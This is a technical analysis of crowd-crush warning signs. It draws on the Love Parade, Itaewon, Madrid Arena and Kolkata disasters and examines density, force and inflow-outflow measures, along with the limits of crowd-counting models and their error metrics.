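At the average density of pen 3, the crowd-pressure index reaches the Mina threshold of 0.02/s² when people's velocities differ by about 5 cm/s. Suppose the people pinned at the front, at ten per square metre, could move at only 1 cm/s, while people near the back, at 7.5 per square metre, swayed at 10 cm/s. The index would be 0.001/s² at the front, a twentieth of the threshold, and 0.075/s² at the back. Staff following a map of the index would go to the back of the pen, away from the people who were suffocating.

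These speeds are assumptions, and the crowd was not completely still. HSE saw "a considerable amount of sway or surge" in the video. The index would probably have risen above the threshold during surges and dropped between them, even if the load on people at the front never let up. It would also have jumped when the barrier broke and people fell forward, but too late to prevent the pile. Local density would have been the better signal at Hillsborough, because it was high throughout pen 3 and did not depend on whether anyone could move.

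### Losing balance

A fall can kill somebody who was breathing normally a moment earlier. People standing still keep their balance as long as their centre of mass is above their base of support, the area under and between their feet. If they are moving, their speed matters too. Chatagnon and colleagues describe a measure called the extrapolated centre of mass, which treats the body as an upside-down pendulum. With x as the position of the centre of mass, v as its velocity, l as the length of the pendulum and g as the acceleration due to gravity, it is

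X = x + v × √(l/g)

For l = 1 m, the square root is about 0.32 seconds. A push that sets somebody moving at 0.5 m/s therefore shifts X forward by 16 cm, roughly to the tips of the toes. If X moves any further, the person has to step or hold on to something, but a packed crowd leaves no room to step, and the nearest thing to hold is a neighbour.

#### Pushes through standing rows

*Forward propagation of a push through a row of people* (2025) measured how far a push travels. Feldmann and Adrian lined up five volunteers on mats and pushed the last one with a punching bag hung from the ceiling. A pressure sensor on the bag recorded the force, and motion-capture suits recorded how everyone moved. Adding up the force over the duration of a push gives its impulse in newton-seconds (Ns). For example, 500 N for a fifth of a second is 100 Ns.

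When the volunteers stood as close together as possible, every push moved all five. Moving all five took a push of more than 75 Ns at elbow distance and about 90 Ns at arm's length. In some trials, the row faced a wall with a second sensor. The impulse on the wall was highest at elbow distance, which the volunteers also considered the most dangerous. Feldmann and Adrian suggest that people at this distance have room to pick up speed but not enough to recover before they hit the next person.

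For a follow-up, Feldmann, Adrian and Boltes (2025), in *Propagation of controlled frontward impulses through standing crowds*, pushed rows of 20 people and groups of up to 36. With J as the impulse in newton-seconds, the speed of the push through a row of 20, in metres per second, was

v = 0.003 × J + 2.256 when people stood as close as possible

v = 0.003 × J + 1.464 at elbow distance

A push of 100 Ns travels at about 2.6 m/s through a tightly packed row and crosses five metres in about two seconds. No control room could warn people in that time, so a monitoring system would have to recognise the conditions in which pushes spread, before a dangerous push occurs.

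Some pushes passed through all 20 people. On average they weakened, but mainly among the last few people they reached, and in a few trials the push seemed to grow stronger on the way. The researchers compare people to a mixture of starch and water, which stiffens when hit hard. Muscles have time to absorb a gentle push but not a violent one. Warning volunteers that a push was coming did not significantly change how far or how fast it travelled.

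The group's arrangement also mattered. When people stood staggered, each behind the shoulders of two others, the push spread sideways, reaching more people but moving each of them less. Crowds of similar density can therefore pass on the same push differently.

The volunteers in the larger experiments were all between 19 and 36, stood on level ground and were pushed from one direction. The results show how a disturbance spreads, but not how much force makes people in a real crowd fall.

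#### What the Love Parade witnesses described

Sieben and Seyfried studied police witness statements, which provide some of the evidence that laboratory tests cannot. Chatagnon and colleagues report that the statements contained 32 references to falling, and that witnesses often mentioned problems with their legs and feet. The 32 references are not a count of falls, because several witnesses may have described the same fall, one witness may have mentioned more than one, and those who died could not give a statement.

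According to the references, falling was a prominent part of what survivors remembered. Software that tracks heads would miss many leg problems, because a trapped foot can make someone fall even when everyone's head is moving normally.

### How density, motion and force are related

High density presses people together, and the force between them can then vary greatly while the density barely changes. The Spanish evacuation drills showed this. They also gave some support to the conjecture that the crowd-pressure index rises with mechanical pressure, at least in a crowd that can still move.

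The relationship has to break down when people are packed so tightly that their bodies lock together, which Chatagnon and colleagues call wedging. They know of no published study that measures when wedging begins. Force can keep rising in a wedged crowd even as movement stops. Little movement at high density can therefore mean that people are waiting calmly or that they are trapped, and the two cases can't be distinguished from a head count or a velocity map.

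People's faces and behaviour might indicate danger. In 1989, HSE suggested counting people in the Hillsborough photographs and videos in places where they were obviously contented, overcrowded or in distress. That would link density to visible suffering but would not measure force. Researchers lack recordings from dangerous crowds that include density, velocity and the force on individual bodies at the same time.

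### Ways to measure force and detect falls

**Instrumented barriers.** Sensors on a barrier or wall can record force continuously, even when nobody moves. Feldmann and Adrian estimate the accuracy of their wall sensor at 7%. But such sensors cover only the people pressed against them. At the Cincinnati concert, they would have missed the line of bodies that rescuers found about nine metres from the nearest wall.

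A total load also doesn't show how the force is divided between people. If four people share 1,600 N, each may feel 400 N, or one may feel 1,300 N and the others 100 N each. Sensors that cover small areas can show this, but they are delicate. The strip on the door frame in the Spanish drills broke before the experiment ended. Cost and maintenance probably discourage venues from fitting them to every barrier, and there is no agreed limit at which to sound an alarm.

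Pressure sensors worn on the body can measure force in parts of a crowd away from barriers. For research at the Roskilde music festival in Denmark, Still's team used six suits that sent pressure and temperature readings by radio, according to *Pressure modelling/analysis*. In a laboratory study described in *Pedestrian Crowd Management Experiments* (2023), two participants wore T-shirts with sensor mats on the back and upper arms, but the mats recorded no data.

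The back mat was the same model that Feldmann and Adrian put on their punching bag. It is about 25 cm square and measures up to 10.3 N per square centimetre, with an accuracy of 5% at full scale. If every part of the mat were wrong by 5% of its maximum in the same direction, the total error would be about 330 N, more than half the force that male volunteers tolerated. The error should usually be smaller. The mat measures only force at right angles to its surface, so it misses sideways friction between bodies.

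Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy, because force can vary so much between neighbours that a handful of wearers in a crowd of thousands will probably not include the person in most danger. Organisers also cannot easily ask an audience to wear sensors, and it would be unethical for them to send volunteers into a crowd they expect to become dangerous.

**Detection of pushing in video.** An overhead camera can cover many more people. Researchers have developed a system for manually rating pushing and deep-learning software to detect it automatically. However, Feldmann and Adrian explain that the behaviour counted as pushing in this work often involves closing gaps, overtaking and pulling forward. People do these things to get ahead. Someone who passes on a push involuntarily, or leans on others because there is no room, may do none of them.

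Even measurements from the body do not always show whether a push has moved somebody. Feldmann and colleagues compared two methods based on motion-capture data with what they saw in the video. The better method wrongly flagged 29 of 1,644 cases and missed 13, while the other wrongly flagged 8 of 1,680 and missed 90. Video software for real crowds has to work without motion-capture suits, so its error rates will probably be higher.

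The strength of a push is even harder to judge. In the experiments with five people, measured impulses varied about as much among pushes that felt equally strong as between weak, medium and strong ones. If the people being pushed cannot judge the force reliably, annotators watching a video are unlikely to do better, and a model trained on their labels would learn the same errors. This may be one reason pushing detection has mostly remained a research tool.

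France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance included software to detect people who have fallen. Detection is easiest when there is clear space around the person. In a packed crowd, people standing nearby hide the fallen person, and others may fall on top. A detector that works well in a station hall could therefore miss the start of a crowd collapse.

A system could instead look for the gap that opens when somebody falls, or for a head that suddenly disappears. But trackers also lose heads behind umbrellas, raised arms and taller people. With 1,500 people in view, about as many as in pen 3, a tracker that lost 1% of heads each minute would report 15 false falls a minute.

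## Inflow, outflow and the warnings that inquiries found

Density, movement and contact force describe people who are already packed together, but many investigators and crowd managers look for danger earlier, when more people are entering a space than can leave it. Keith Still's expert report on the Love Parade, summarised in *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures*, attributes most past crowd disasters to a failure to regulate flow in busy places. A 2014 guide from India's national disaster authority, described in Outlook India's *When Crowds Turn Deadly* (2026), lists similar warnings: attendance above estimates, narrow entrances and exits, and inadequate holding areas.

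### The balance equation

The number of people in a space changes only when somebody crosses its boundary. With flows in people per second and the area in square metres, this gives

change in density per second = (inflow − outflow) / area

Suppose 900 people stand in a space of 300 m², which is three per square metre. If five people enter and three leave every second, the crowd grows by two people per second and the density by 0.4 people per square metre per minute. After 7.5 minutes there are 1,800 people in the space, or six per square metre.

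Turned round, the equation gives the time left before the density reaches a chosen limit:

time left = area × (limit − current density) / (inflow − outflow)

In the example, a density alarm set at five would sound after five minutes, two and a half minutes before the density reached six. Comparing inflow with outflow would give the full 7.5 minutes of warning, provided the flows stayed the same. But outflow often falls as a crowd gets denser, as it did at Mina. If it dropped from three people per second to one halfway through that time, the density would reach six after 5.6 minutes.

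The equation also gives only the average density. If the densest spot is about twice as dense as the average, part of this crowd is already at a density of six when the calculation begins. An operator who wants early warning therefore has to start counting while the space is still fairly empty.

In *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster* (Liang, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a simulation of the Itaewon crush applies the same principle at every point of the street:

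∂ρ/∂t + ∂(ρu)/∂x + ∂(ρv)/∂y = 0

Here ρ is the density of one stream of people, and u and v are its velocities in two directions. Adding up the equation over an area cancels all movement inside it and leaves only the flow across the boundary. Cameras can therefore watch the entrances and exits, where people are usually easier to count than in the middle of a packed crowd.

### The Love Parade

Visitors to the 2010 Love Parade reached the festival site through a road tunnel and up a ramp 26 metres wide and 130 metres long. They entered the tunnel from both ends, through gates to the east and west, and met at the foot of the ramp. People leaving were supposed to use a smaller side ramp, but hardly anyone did.

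The organisers' own forecast of arrivals alone exceeded the ramp's safe capacity. They expected 55,000 people an hour to arrive between 14:00 and 17:00 and 90,000 in the hour after that, while as many as 55,000 left. According to Still, fences had narrowed the ramp to 10.59 metres at one point. At his safe limit of 82 people per metre per minute, it could carry about 52,000 people an hour in both directions together.

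This calculation identified a real weakness but got its location wrong. Actual flows were 30–50% below the forecast, and no significant jam formed at the narrow point before police began controlling the flow there. The queue formed at the top of the ramp. Sieben and Seyfried summarise a 2021 report by the court's expert witness, who found that fences there left an opening of 28 metres instead of the planned 45 or more. Arriving visitors stopped to look at the music trucks, people leaving crossed their path, and the trucks got stuck in the crowd.

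The result of the balance equation depends on where the operator draws the boundary. Between 15:00 and 15:40, estimates from surveillance video put arrivals at 450 to 750 people per minute and departures at 40 to 250. A surplus of 500 people per minute, spread over the festival site's 100,000 m², adds only 0.3 people per square metre in an hour. The same surplus confined to the ramp would add almost nine. The site as a whole never became overcrowded, so a single count for the entire event would have missed the danger.

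#### Two and a half hours of warnings

Congestion at the top of the ramp began at about 14:15, and by 14:42 the queue had reached almost back to the tunnel. The crowd manager wanted police support, but according to the organisers, the liaison officer had no working radio or mobile phone. The police recorded the request at 15:16. The responsible officer arrived at about 15:30, during a change of shift, when visitors were already starting to climb the slopes beside the ramp.

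Between 15:50 and 16:02, police formed a cordon on each side of the tunnel and began controlling the flow in the middle of the ramp. They planned to hold people back for about ten minutes while the queue at the top cleared. At about 16:06, only a few visitors were between the cordons. A density camera over the lower ramp would have shown an almost empty area about half an hour before people began to fall there.

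The missing people were waiting behind the cordons. The eastern cordon gave way at about 16:15 and the western one about five minutes later, while the cordon on the ramp still blocked both directions. People coming up from the tunnel met people trying to leave, and neither group could get past the other.

Half the ramp covers 1,690 m². Filling it from empty to eight people per square metre in the 20 minutes before turbulence appeared would require arrivals to exceed departures by roughly 680 people per minute. That surplus is within the range of arrival rates estimated earlier that afternoon.

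People also kept coming in through the outer gates. Police had ordered both closed at about 15:55, but the western one stood open from 16:02 to 16:55 because the crowd outside it was becoming dangerous too. At 16:35, those in charge widened a gap in the fence there to relieve the pressure, and everyone who had been waiting could walk into the tunnel. The first turbulence appears in videos of the ramp at almost the same moment, from about 16:34. (Gu and colleagues later interpreted two clips of this movement as oscillation.)

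The fire brigade reported people being overrun at 16:39, five minutes after the turbulence began. An order to stop all inflow followed at about 16:48, and the first reports of deaths came at 17:02. An alarm based on turbulence might have given five minutes' warning, while the queue at the top of the ramp had been visible for well over two hours.

Even a perfect alarm would have left staff at the Love Parade with few good options. The ramp had no working loudspeakers, and the mobile phone networks were overloaded from 15:30. Closing the gates moved the danger outside, where some people had reported difficulty breathing as early as 13:40. A warning about the balance between inflow and outflow is most useful if staff can redirect people to somewhere with enough room, and here they would have needed to do so well before people reached the gates.

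### Itaewon

More than 150 people died on 29 October 2022 in a sloping alley between two streets in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. The alley is 3.2 metres wide at its narrowest. People entered it from both ends, so those going in at each end were in the way of those trying to leave there.

Dense counterflow may reduce capacity only slightly while people can still get past each other. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* cites an estimated reduction of 6–14%. But once the two streams block each other, outflow can fall almost to zero while people keep arriving at the back, so a capacity estimate based on moving crowds gives no warning of the blockage.

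Liang and colleagues combined mobile phone data with official records of the evening. Phone signals indicated more than 38,000 visitors in the neighbourhood, over three times the October average. In one of three smaller areas, the population was 650% above normal. These data could show that the district was filling up, but not that two streams of people were about to block one alley.

People in the crowd gave more precise warnings. At 18:34, a caller in the alley told police that people risked being crushed and asked them to take control. At 20:09, another reported people pushing, falling and getting hurt. Police had received 11 calls about overcrowding by 22:11. The fatal crush came at about 22:15, roughly three hours and 40 minutes after the first call.

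#### Emergency calls as a signal

Callers can report whether people can breathe and stay on their feet, which cameras cannot measure, and their reports don't require gates or sensors. A monitoring system could group calls by place, look for words such as "crushed" or "can't breathe", and alert someone when several people report the same spot.

Liang and colleagues undervalue the calls by interpreting them mainly as evidence of growing panic. A caller who says that people may be crushed and asks police to control the crowd is reporting a physical danger and proposing a reasonable response. Software that scored calls by how frightened the caller sounded could give less weight to a calm, accurate report.

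Calls are an imperfect signal too. A caller sees only a few metres of the crowd, and more people usually call the police on a busy night. The authorities in Seoul had expected an increase, which may have made the calls seem less unusual. If the phone network fails, the calls stop just when people need help. At the Love Parade, a drop in calls after 15:30 could have meant only that people could not get through.

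#### The response

Police responded to the calls, but mostly without relieving the alley. They sent 50 people to various stations after the third call and more officers to the exits of the underground station after the sixth and eighth. At 21:34, they deployed 20 military police officers to manage traffic. The plans for the evening had focused on illegal activity and disorder, with little detail on how to handle a dangerously large crowd.

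One earlier measure seems to have made the congestion worse. From 18:30, people could walk on the roadway of the southern street, a change meant to increase the street's capacity. Liang and colleagues argue that this also sent more people towards the alley, which could not carry more.

Comparing inflow with outflow in the alley would have given much less warning than the calls did. In the simulation, the alley is about 40 metres long and less than four metres wide, so it covers less than 160 m². If one more person entered than left each second, the density would rise from three to seven people per square metre in less than 11 minutes. An operator would have had to count people on the surrounding streets to get hours of warning.

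Nobody knows the real balance between inflow and outflow. Liang and colleagues had too little traffic data to estimate arrivals directly, so their software raised or lowered the inflow based on congestion in the simulated street. The simulation reached an average density of 7.6 people per square metre and a maximum of almost ten. These figures are plausible, but the model was set up to reproduce a crush, so they cannot show when a real density alarm would have sounded.

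### Madrid Arena

Five young women died after a crush at a Halloween party in the Madrid Arena in 2012. *Simulation of counter flow pedestrian dynamics in hallways using spheropolygons* (2013) reports that the organisers had permission to sell 9,000 tickets, but a judge found that they had issued 19,000. The ground floor was packed when the main performer came on, and people outside were still trying to get in.

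In this case, the first warning was available before there was a crowd for a camera to see. Anyone with access to the ticket records could have compared the two numbers, and a count at the doors could have stopped admissions at 9,000. However, the people best placed to know about the excess had sold the tickets, and a warning that goes only to the organiser may achieve little if the organiser profits from ignoring it.

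The paper gives a density of four people per square metre, which is below many alarm limits. If that figure is an average for the whole venue, the ground floor and the hallways may have been much denser.

### What is known about the Kolkata crush

The crush in Kolkata happened at about 19:30 on 17 October 2026, in a pandal, a temporary pavilion built for the Hindu festival of Durga Puja. The Calcutta High Court's order in *Tapas Kumar Dey vs The State Of West Bengal & Ors* (2026) records 19 deaths and about 25 injuries. The causes are still being investigated, but early accounts describe a sudden change in the balance between inflow and outflow.

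When it started to rain, nobody wanted to leave the pandal and people at the entrance kept pushing to get in for shelter, according to a visitor quoted in IANS's *Eyewitnesses recount horror, say crowd mismanagement, sudden rain led to Kolkata stampede* (2026). A police source gave the same explanation in IANS's *Kolkata stampede* (2026) and said the pandal was far over capacity.

Preliminary police findings, reported in Daily Pioneer's *Chorbagan stampede* (2026), also describe people gathering near the exit to avoid the rain. The crowd grew, people jostled, and several tripped over one another. The first fall was about 11 feet (3.4 metres) from the exit gate.

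After visiting the site, the head of the official inquiry called the entrance and exit very narrow and the lighting poor, according to IANS's *Entry and exit routes were pathetically narrow* (2026). She added that police had said the emergency exit was closed at the time, but she drew no conclusions about the cause.

An announcement may also have contributed. Police have arrested two people for allegedly causing chaos by announcing that part of the pandal was collapsing. The petition before the High Court alleges that a false announcement triggered the surge, but the court made no finding on this. If the allegation is true, the rain may have packed the pandal before the announcement set the crowd moving. *Bengal Forms SIT to Probe Chorbagan Stampede, Seeks Report in 3 Months* (Chowdhuri, 2026) lists weather and rumours among the matters for the inquiry, which is due to report in January 2027.

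Investigators have not published gate counts, a density, or the time between the start of the rain and the first person falling. Gate counts might have given only a short warning, and a weather forecast would have given more. In a hypothetical 200 m² pavilion with 400 people inside, two people enter and two leave every second, so the number inside stays constant. If rain raises the inflow to three per second and cuts the outflow to 0.5 per second, the density rises from two to seven people per square metre in less than seven minutes.

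### Comparing the four disasters

| Disaster | First recorded sign | Lead time | Density alarm in time? | What hindered a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love Parade, 2010 | Congestion at the top of the ramp, 14:15 | About 2 h 25 min before the first report of people being overrun | Probably at the top of the ramp; late at the foot, which was almost empty at 16:06 | Failed communications, opposing flows and dangerous queues at the gates |
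| Itaewon, 2022 | Call from the alley, 18:34 | 1 h 35 min before a call reporting injuries; 3 h 41 min before the fatal crush | Probably, with a camera in the alley | Plans centred on disorder; officers sent elsewhere |
| Madrid Arena, 2012 | 19,000 tickets issued instead of 9,000 | Potentially from when sales passed the limit | Uncertain; the reported density is only four per m² | Organisers oversold the event |
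| Kolkata, 2026 | People stop leaving because of rain | Unknown | Unknown | Narrow gates and a closed emergency exit; inquiry continues |

The answers about density alarms are judgements, because nobody has published a continuous record of local density for any of these places. At Itaewon, people were falling two hours before the fatal crush, so the alley was probably dense enough by then to trigger an alarm set at five people per square metre. It would have been harder to persuade staff to keep treating the alarm as urgent after an hour or two without deaths.

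### Limits of counting people in and out

Counting errors build up over time. Suppose a system misses 2% of people who enter but counts everyone who leaves. After 50,000 people have entered and 45,000 have left, 5,000 are inside, but the system reports 4,000. The error grows as more people arrive, even if the number inside stays the same.

Counting errors affect the difference between the two flows less. If five people enter per second and three leave, the same counter would report a surplus of 1.9 people per second instead of 2. An operator can therefore trust the current rate more than the running total, and should correct the total regularly with a head count or a density estimate from inside the space.

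Inflow normally exceeds outflow while an event fills up, so an alarm that sounded whenever this happened would go off at every concert. The time left before the space reaches its limit is a better trigger, but it requires an agreed limit and a guess about future arrivals.

Open streets are harder still because people can enter from side roads, shops and stations. Software can draw a virtual line across a street and count the people who cross it, but the balance of inflow and outflow can be wrong if a side street is unwatched. Phone data cover the whole district, but in less detail.

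Inflow and outflow can also balance when a crowd is jammed. When police closed the cordon on the Love Parade ramp, nobody crossed it in either direction. A counter at that line would have recorded zero inflow and zero outflow while crowds grew on both sides. The system also has to count arrivals at the back of the queue and treat a sudden fall in outflow as a warning in itself. Helbing and colleagues found a similar early drop in flow at Mina.

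Some accidents happen without a long build-up. Sieben and Seyfried mention a crowd that ran from an outdoor festival in Minsk to a metro station in 1999 to escape a thunderstorm. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* mentions a crush in Baghdad in 2005 after rumours of a suicide bombing. In such cases, counts at the gates may look normal until people start to run. The counts can still help organisers judge how dangerous a sudden rush would be, because a nearly full space has less room to absorb it.

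### Were the signs as clear at the time?

Investigators know where people died, so they can look back for earlier signs of danger there. Staff on the day had to pick those signs out from many others. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* notes that problems are easier to identify afterwards than when people must make decisions with limited information.

In its own timeline, for example, the paper describes events at about 13:00 as the first sign that crowd management would not work as planned. At that time, staff closed ten of the 16 entry lanes on each side to reduce the inflow, which such lanes are designed to allow. The organisers then reported no significant queues in the entry area between 13:45 and 14:15. Other reports describe 20,000 people pressing to get in at the western gate at 13:33. The organisers had an interest in describing a calm start, so their account deserves some caution,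 but the conflict shows that even the presence of a queue can be hard to establish.

Still's calculation of the ramp's capacity has a similar problem, because the fences that narrowed the ramp apparently did not appear on the maps. At the full width of 26 metres, his safe limit allows about 128,000 people an hour, enough for the organisers' forecast in every hour except the last. A planner who trusted the maps would therefore have had a much weaker warning.

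People's behaviour was ambiguous too. The paper proposes a scale of warning signs from 0 to 8. Level 5, when people ignore fences or try to get out, calls for evacuation. By that standard, staff should have started clearing the ramp at 15:31. But the scale was drawn up after a study of this disaster, and festival visitors also climb fences to skip a queue. Even at about 16:30, visitors looking down on the ramp did not sense an emergency.

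Some of the warnings cannot be attributed to hindsight, because the people who gave them recognised a problem without knowing the outcome. The crowd manager asked for help more than an hour before the turbulence, and the first Itaewon caller asked police to control the crowd more than three hours before the deaths. Testing whether such requests would make a reliable alarm would require records of similar calls from busy nights that ended safely.

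## How crowd-monitoring models are trained and what their scores reward

Crowd-counting software is trained on the positions of heads in photographs. This is much simpler information than the people who called the police from Itaewon could give, such as whether they were being crushed. Developers usually judge the software by how close its total comes to a human count.

### From dots to a count

*Optimising CSRNet with parameter-free attention mechanisms for crowd counting in public transport* (Rostamza, Del Re and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training procedure. It uses CSRNet, a neural network that many later crowd counters build on, and ShanghaiTech, a standard set of 1,198 photographs. Part A contains internet photographs of dense crowds, and Part B contains sparser street scenes from Shanghai. The annotations mark 330,165 people, each with a dot on the head.

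A dot is too small a target for a network to hit exactly, so the software spreads each one into a blob whose values add up to one. With xᵢ as the position of head i and G as a Gaussian of width σᵢ, the resulting density map is

F(x) = Σᵢ G(x − xᵢ; σᵢ)

For Part A, each blob's width is 0.3 times the average distance to the three nearest heads, so the blobs shrink as people pack together. For Part B, the width is always 15 pixels. The map adds up to the number of people in the photograph, apart from small losses at the edges.

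The network receives the photograph without the dots and produces a map of its own. Training adjusts its 16 million parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the difference between the two maps:

L = (1/2N) × Σᵢ ‖Zᵢ − Fᵢ‖²

Here Zᵢ is the network's map for photograph i, Fᵢ is the map made from the dots, and N is the number of photographs processed together. The software subtracts one map from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up. After training, it gets a count by adding up the pixel values in the network's map.

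This procedure uses no information about injury. Two photographs with heads in the same positions get identical labels, even if the people in one cannot breathe. If the network raised its density estimate where faces looked strained, its loss would increase, and further training would remove the effect.

### From pixels to square metres

The map gives people per pixel. To get people per square metre, the software has to know how much ground each part of the picture covers. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (Roy Choudhury, Karmakar and Mitra, 2026) describes a festival monitoring system that measures people per square metre using a homography, a matrix that converts points in a picture of a flat surface into points on a plan of that surface. The system detects people, places them on the plan, counts them in each zone and divides by the zone's area. Surveying the reference points for the homography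 takes about 45 minutes at a site with 20 cameras.

Small calibration errors matter because area depends on the square of length. If the software overestimates every distance by 10%, it overestimates the area by 21%, and a true density of seven people per square metre appears as 5.8.

Calibrating to the ground can cause a larger error if the software locates heads. The line from the camera through a head meets the ground behind the person. With the camera at height H and heads at height h, this stretches all distances by a factor of H/(H − h). For a camera at 10 metres and heads at 1.7 metres, the factor is 1.2, so a density of seven appears as 4.8. Calibrating to a plane at head height avoids the problem on level ground.

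Roy Choudhury and colleagues report an average density error of 3.2 people per square metre, roughly the difference between a density of four and one of seven. For a surge at a victory parade, they give a density range of 4.6 to 8.9 and an average error of 3.5. If that range refers to the true densities, always guessing the midpoint, 6.75, would have been more accurate than the system, because the error could not have exceeded 2.15.

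### What an average error hides

Most research on crowd counting reports the *mean absolute error* (MAE). With Cᵢ as the predicted count for image i and Tᵢ as the true count, it is

MAE = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Cᵢ − Tᵢ|

MAE gives every image the same weight, so a model can score well despite large errors in a few packed scenes if most of the images are easy. Suppose a test set has 95 images of about 100 people and five images of about 1,500. Model A is wrong by 10 people in each sparse image and by 500 in each dense one. Model B is wrong by 30 and 150, respectively. Model A has the better MAE, 34.5 against 36, although its errors in the dense scenes are more than three times as large.

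Many papers also report the root-mean-square error, which squares the errors, averages them, and takes the square root. This gives large errors more weight. In the example, it is 112 for Model A and 44 for Model B, so the ranking reverses.

Real test sets are similarly uneven. *Counting in the 2020s* (2022) examined a counter that had an MAE of 72 on a large benchmark. The standard deviation of its errors was 376, and it could count about 150 people in a picture with nobody in it.

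A change that improves counts in ordinary scenes can make them worse in dense ones. Rostamza and colleagues tested ten modifications of CSRNet. All ten reduced the error on street scenes, where the original network had an MAE of 10.6, and increased it on dense crowds, where the original had an MAE of 68.2. The team was designing for buses and trains, so it reasonably focused on the street scenes. A developer who used one of these modifications to monitor a pilgrimage would get less accurate counts than with the original network.

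*HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on Hajj video without training them on it. SAM3Count outlines each person and counts the outlines, YOLO-World draws boxes around bodies, and APGCC marks heads. The table gives the MAE of each model.

| People in the frame | SAM3Count | YOLO-World | APGCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 16 | 30 | 136 |
| 100 to 300 | 62 | 100 | 184 |
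| 300 to 1,000 | 308 | 305 | 115 |
| All of the above | 70 | 92 | 153 |
| About 1,700 (separate video) | 1,698 | 1,699 | 392 |

SAM3Count had the best average, but it missed almost everyone in the densest video. Pilgrims in similar white clothing merged into a single outline, so its count tended to fall as the crowd grew. Across the eight less extreme videos, its count had a correlation of −0.89 with the true count. An alarm based on this count would have become less likely to sound as the crowd grew.

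The "true" count also leaves people out. AlYabis and colleagues told annotators to exclude anyone who was heavily hidden by others. This makes the labels more consistent, but annotators omit more people as the crowd gets tighter, so a model with a perfect score would still undercount.

Errors can also cancel out. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) gives the example of a model that should count ten apples but misses three and counts three tomatoes instead, so its total is still right. In the same way, a crowd counter could miss 60 people at a barrier, add 60 at the back and score an error of zero. The MAE of the total does not penalise this, but the training loss does because it compares the maps pixel by pixel.

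### Undercounting in drone footage

Crowd-counting models usually become less accurate when the camera, height or lighting differs from the training images. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (August 2026), by AlAnoud AllGhayth and two colleagues, tested whether a model could correct itself on new drone footage without labels. All three work at the Riyadh company that produced the Hajj benchmark.

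Researchers adapted a CSRNet model while it was running. They recalculated the averages and spreads that the network uses to scale its internal signals, so that unfamiliar footage would produce signals more like those from training. Some versions of the method also adjusted the network to give more confident predictions.

In the densest scenes, with more than 291 people, the unadapted model undercounted by about 195 people on average and the adapted one by about 98. For both models, the mean absolute error almost equaled the mean undercount, so they overcounted hardly any dense frames. In scenes with 129 to 291 people, adaptation reduced the average undercount from 170 to 96, which means the adapted model still missed about a third or more of the people.

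Adaptation clearly helped, but half of the undercount remained, so the abstract's claim that it "repairs the dense-scene undercounting" is too strong. The error figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that moving to the new footage added 48 to an error of 14.6, which gives about 63, but the errors in its three density bands average about 145.

#### Why conservation of people does not help

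The study also tried to check the model's counts with the balance equation for inflow and outflow. With D as the predicted density, v as the velocity measured from the video, and t and t + 1 as successive frames, the software calculates a residual at every pixel:

r = Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ + ∇·(Dₜv)

The first two terms give the change in density, and the last gives the net outflow. If the predictions are consistent with the movement, the residual r is zero. A non-zero residual was meant to reveal counting errors, which the model could then reduce without labels.

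This check cannot reveal an undercount that is proportional everywhere. Suppose an area contains 1,000 people, then 60 enter and 40 leave, so the next frame contains 1,020. A model that detects half of them reports 500 people, 30 arrivals, 20 departures and then 510 people, so its figures still balance. In the equation, multiplying D by any factor c also multiplies the residual r by c, so a residual of zero stays at zero.

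Reducing the residual could even encourage undercounting. If noise makes r differ from zero, halving every density cuts r² to a quarter, and a map with nobody in it has a residual of zero. The effect in the experiments was small. Adding the check to the other adaptation method changed the MAE by between −0.05 and 0.28 people in four tests, and adding 40% noise to the measured movement changed it by 0.05.

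The check could still detect errors that are not proportional. For example, if people become harder to see as they move from a loose area into a packed one, some will seem to disappear. The paper suggests the residual might be useful for such occlusion but did not test this.

Proportional undercounting also affects a warning based on inflow and outflow. In the earlier example of a 300 m² space, the density would rise from three to six people per square metre in 7.5 minutes. A model that detected half the people would give a starting density of 1.5 and a surplus of one person per second instead of two. It would predict that the density would reach six in 22.5 minutes, three times the actual time.

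#### The inflow warning

The drone system's alarm, mentioned earlier, warns when more people seem to be entering an area than leaving it. It went off 4.4 seconds before one of the two dangerous episodes in the six full-length clips and missed the other. In the clip where it worked, the warning covered every dangerous frame, but its precision was 23%, so about three quarters of the frames that triggered it were not marked as dangerous.

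The abstract describes this more favourably, stating that the module "fires on real congestion episodes in 2 of 6" clips. A reader would conclude that it detected both episodes. The main text reports the miss and recommends using the signal only to direct an operator's attention.

The 4.4 seconds of lead time are before the start of annotated congestion, not before an injury, and the paper reports no injuries in the clips. The system does not convert pixels to metres, so it can detect that an area is filling up but cannot measure how many people there are per square metre.

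Ideally, a monitoring system would detect when its own counts had become unreliable. The study tried to do this by measuring how far the network's internal signals had moved from their usual values. Motion blur and heavy image compression more than doubled the counting error but barely changed these signals. The team therefore recommends adapting continuously instead of waiting for the signals to shift.

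### How position errors affect three danger criteria

Some systems use the positions of phones or GPS bracelets instead of video. *The Impact of Position Errors on Crowd Simulation* (2018) simulated up to 10,240 people on a simplified Jamarat Bridge and moved their starting positions by random errors of up to 10 metres (root mean square). The study ran each setting 1,000 times and recorded a "stampede" whenever one of three criteria crossed its threshold, though nobody in the simulation fell or suffocated.

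The density threshold for a "stampede" was seven people per square metre within a small circle around each person. With a radius of one metre and 320 people, the share of runs with a "stampede" ranged from 8% to about 33%, depending on the size of the position error. Errors can hide danger by spreading out a tight group, or create clusters that do not exist. Under the study's error formula, with a typical error of five metres, only about 4% of people appear within a metre of their true position, so a map of local density at that scale bears little resemblance to the real crowd.

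With a smoothing radius of one metre and a threshold of 0.04/s², the crowd-pressure index almost always indicated a "stampede" for as few as 20 people, even without position errors. A larger radius made the index less sensitive. Position errors changed the result in both directions, mostly at intermediate crowd sizes, where the outcome was already uncertain.

The researchers calculated force by multiplying each person's mass by their acceleration, and set the threshold at 4,500 newtons. With 40 people, about 45% of runs crossed it, and position errors mattered most with 20 people. However, this calculation gives the net force on a person, so it detects sudden changes of speed but misses steady compression. Somebody squeezed equally from the front and back does not accelerate, so the calculated force is zero. A 70 kg person would have to accelerate at 64 m/s², more than six times the acceleration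 due to gravity, to reach the threshold.

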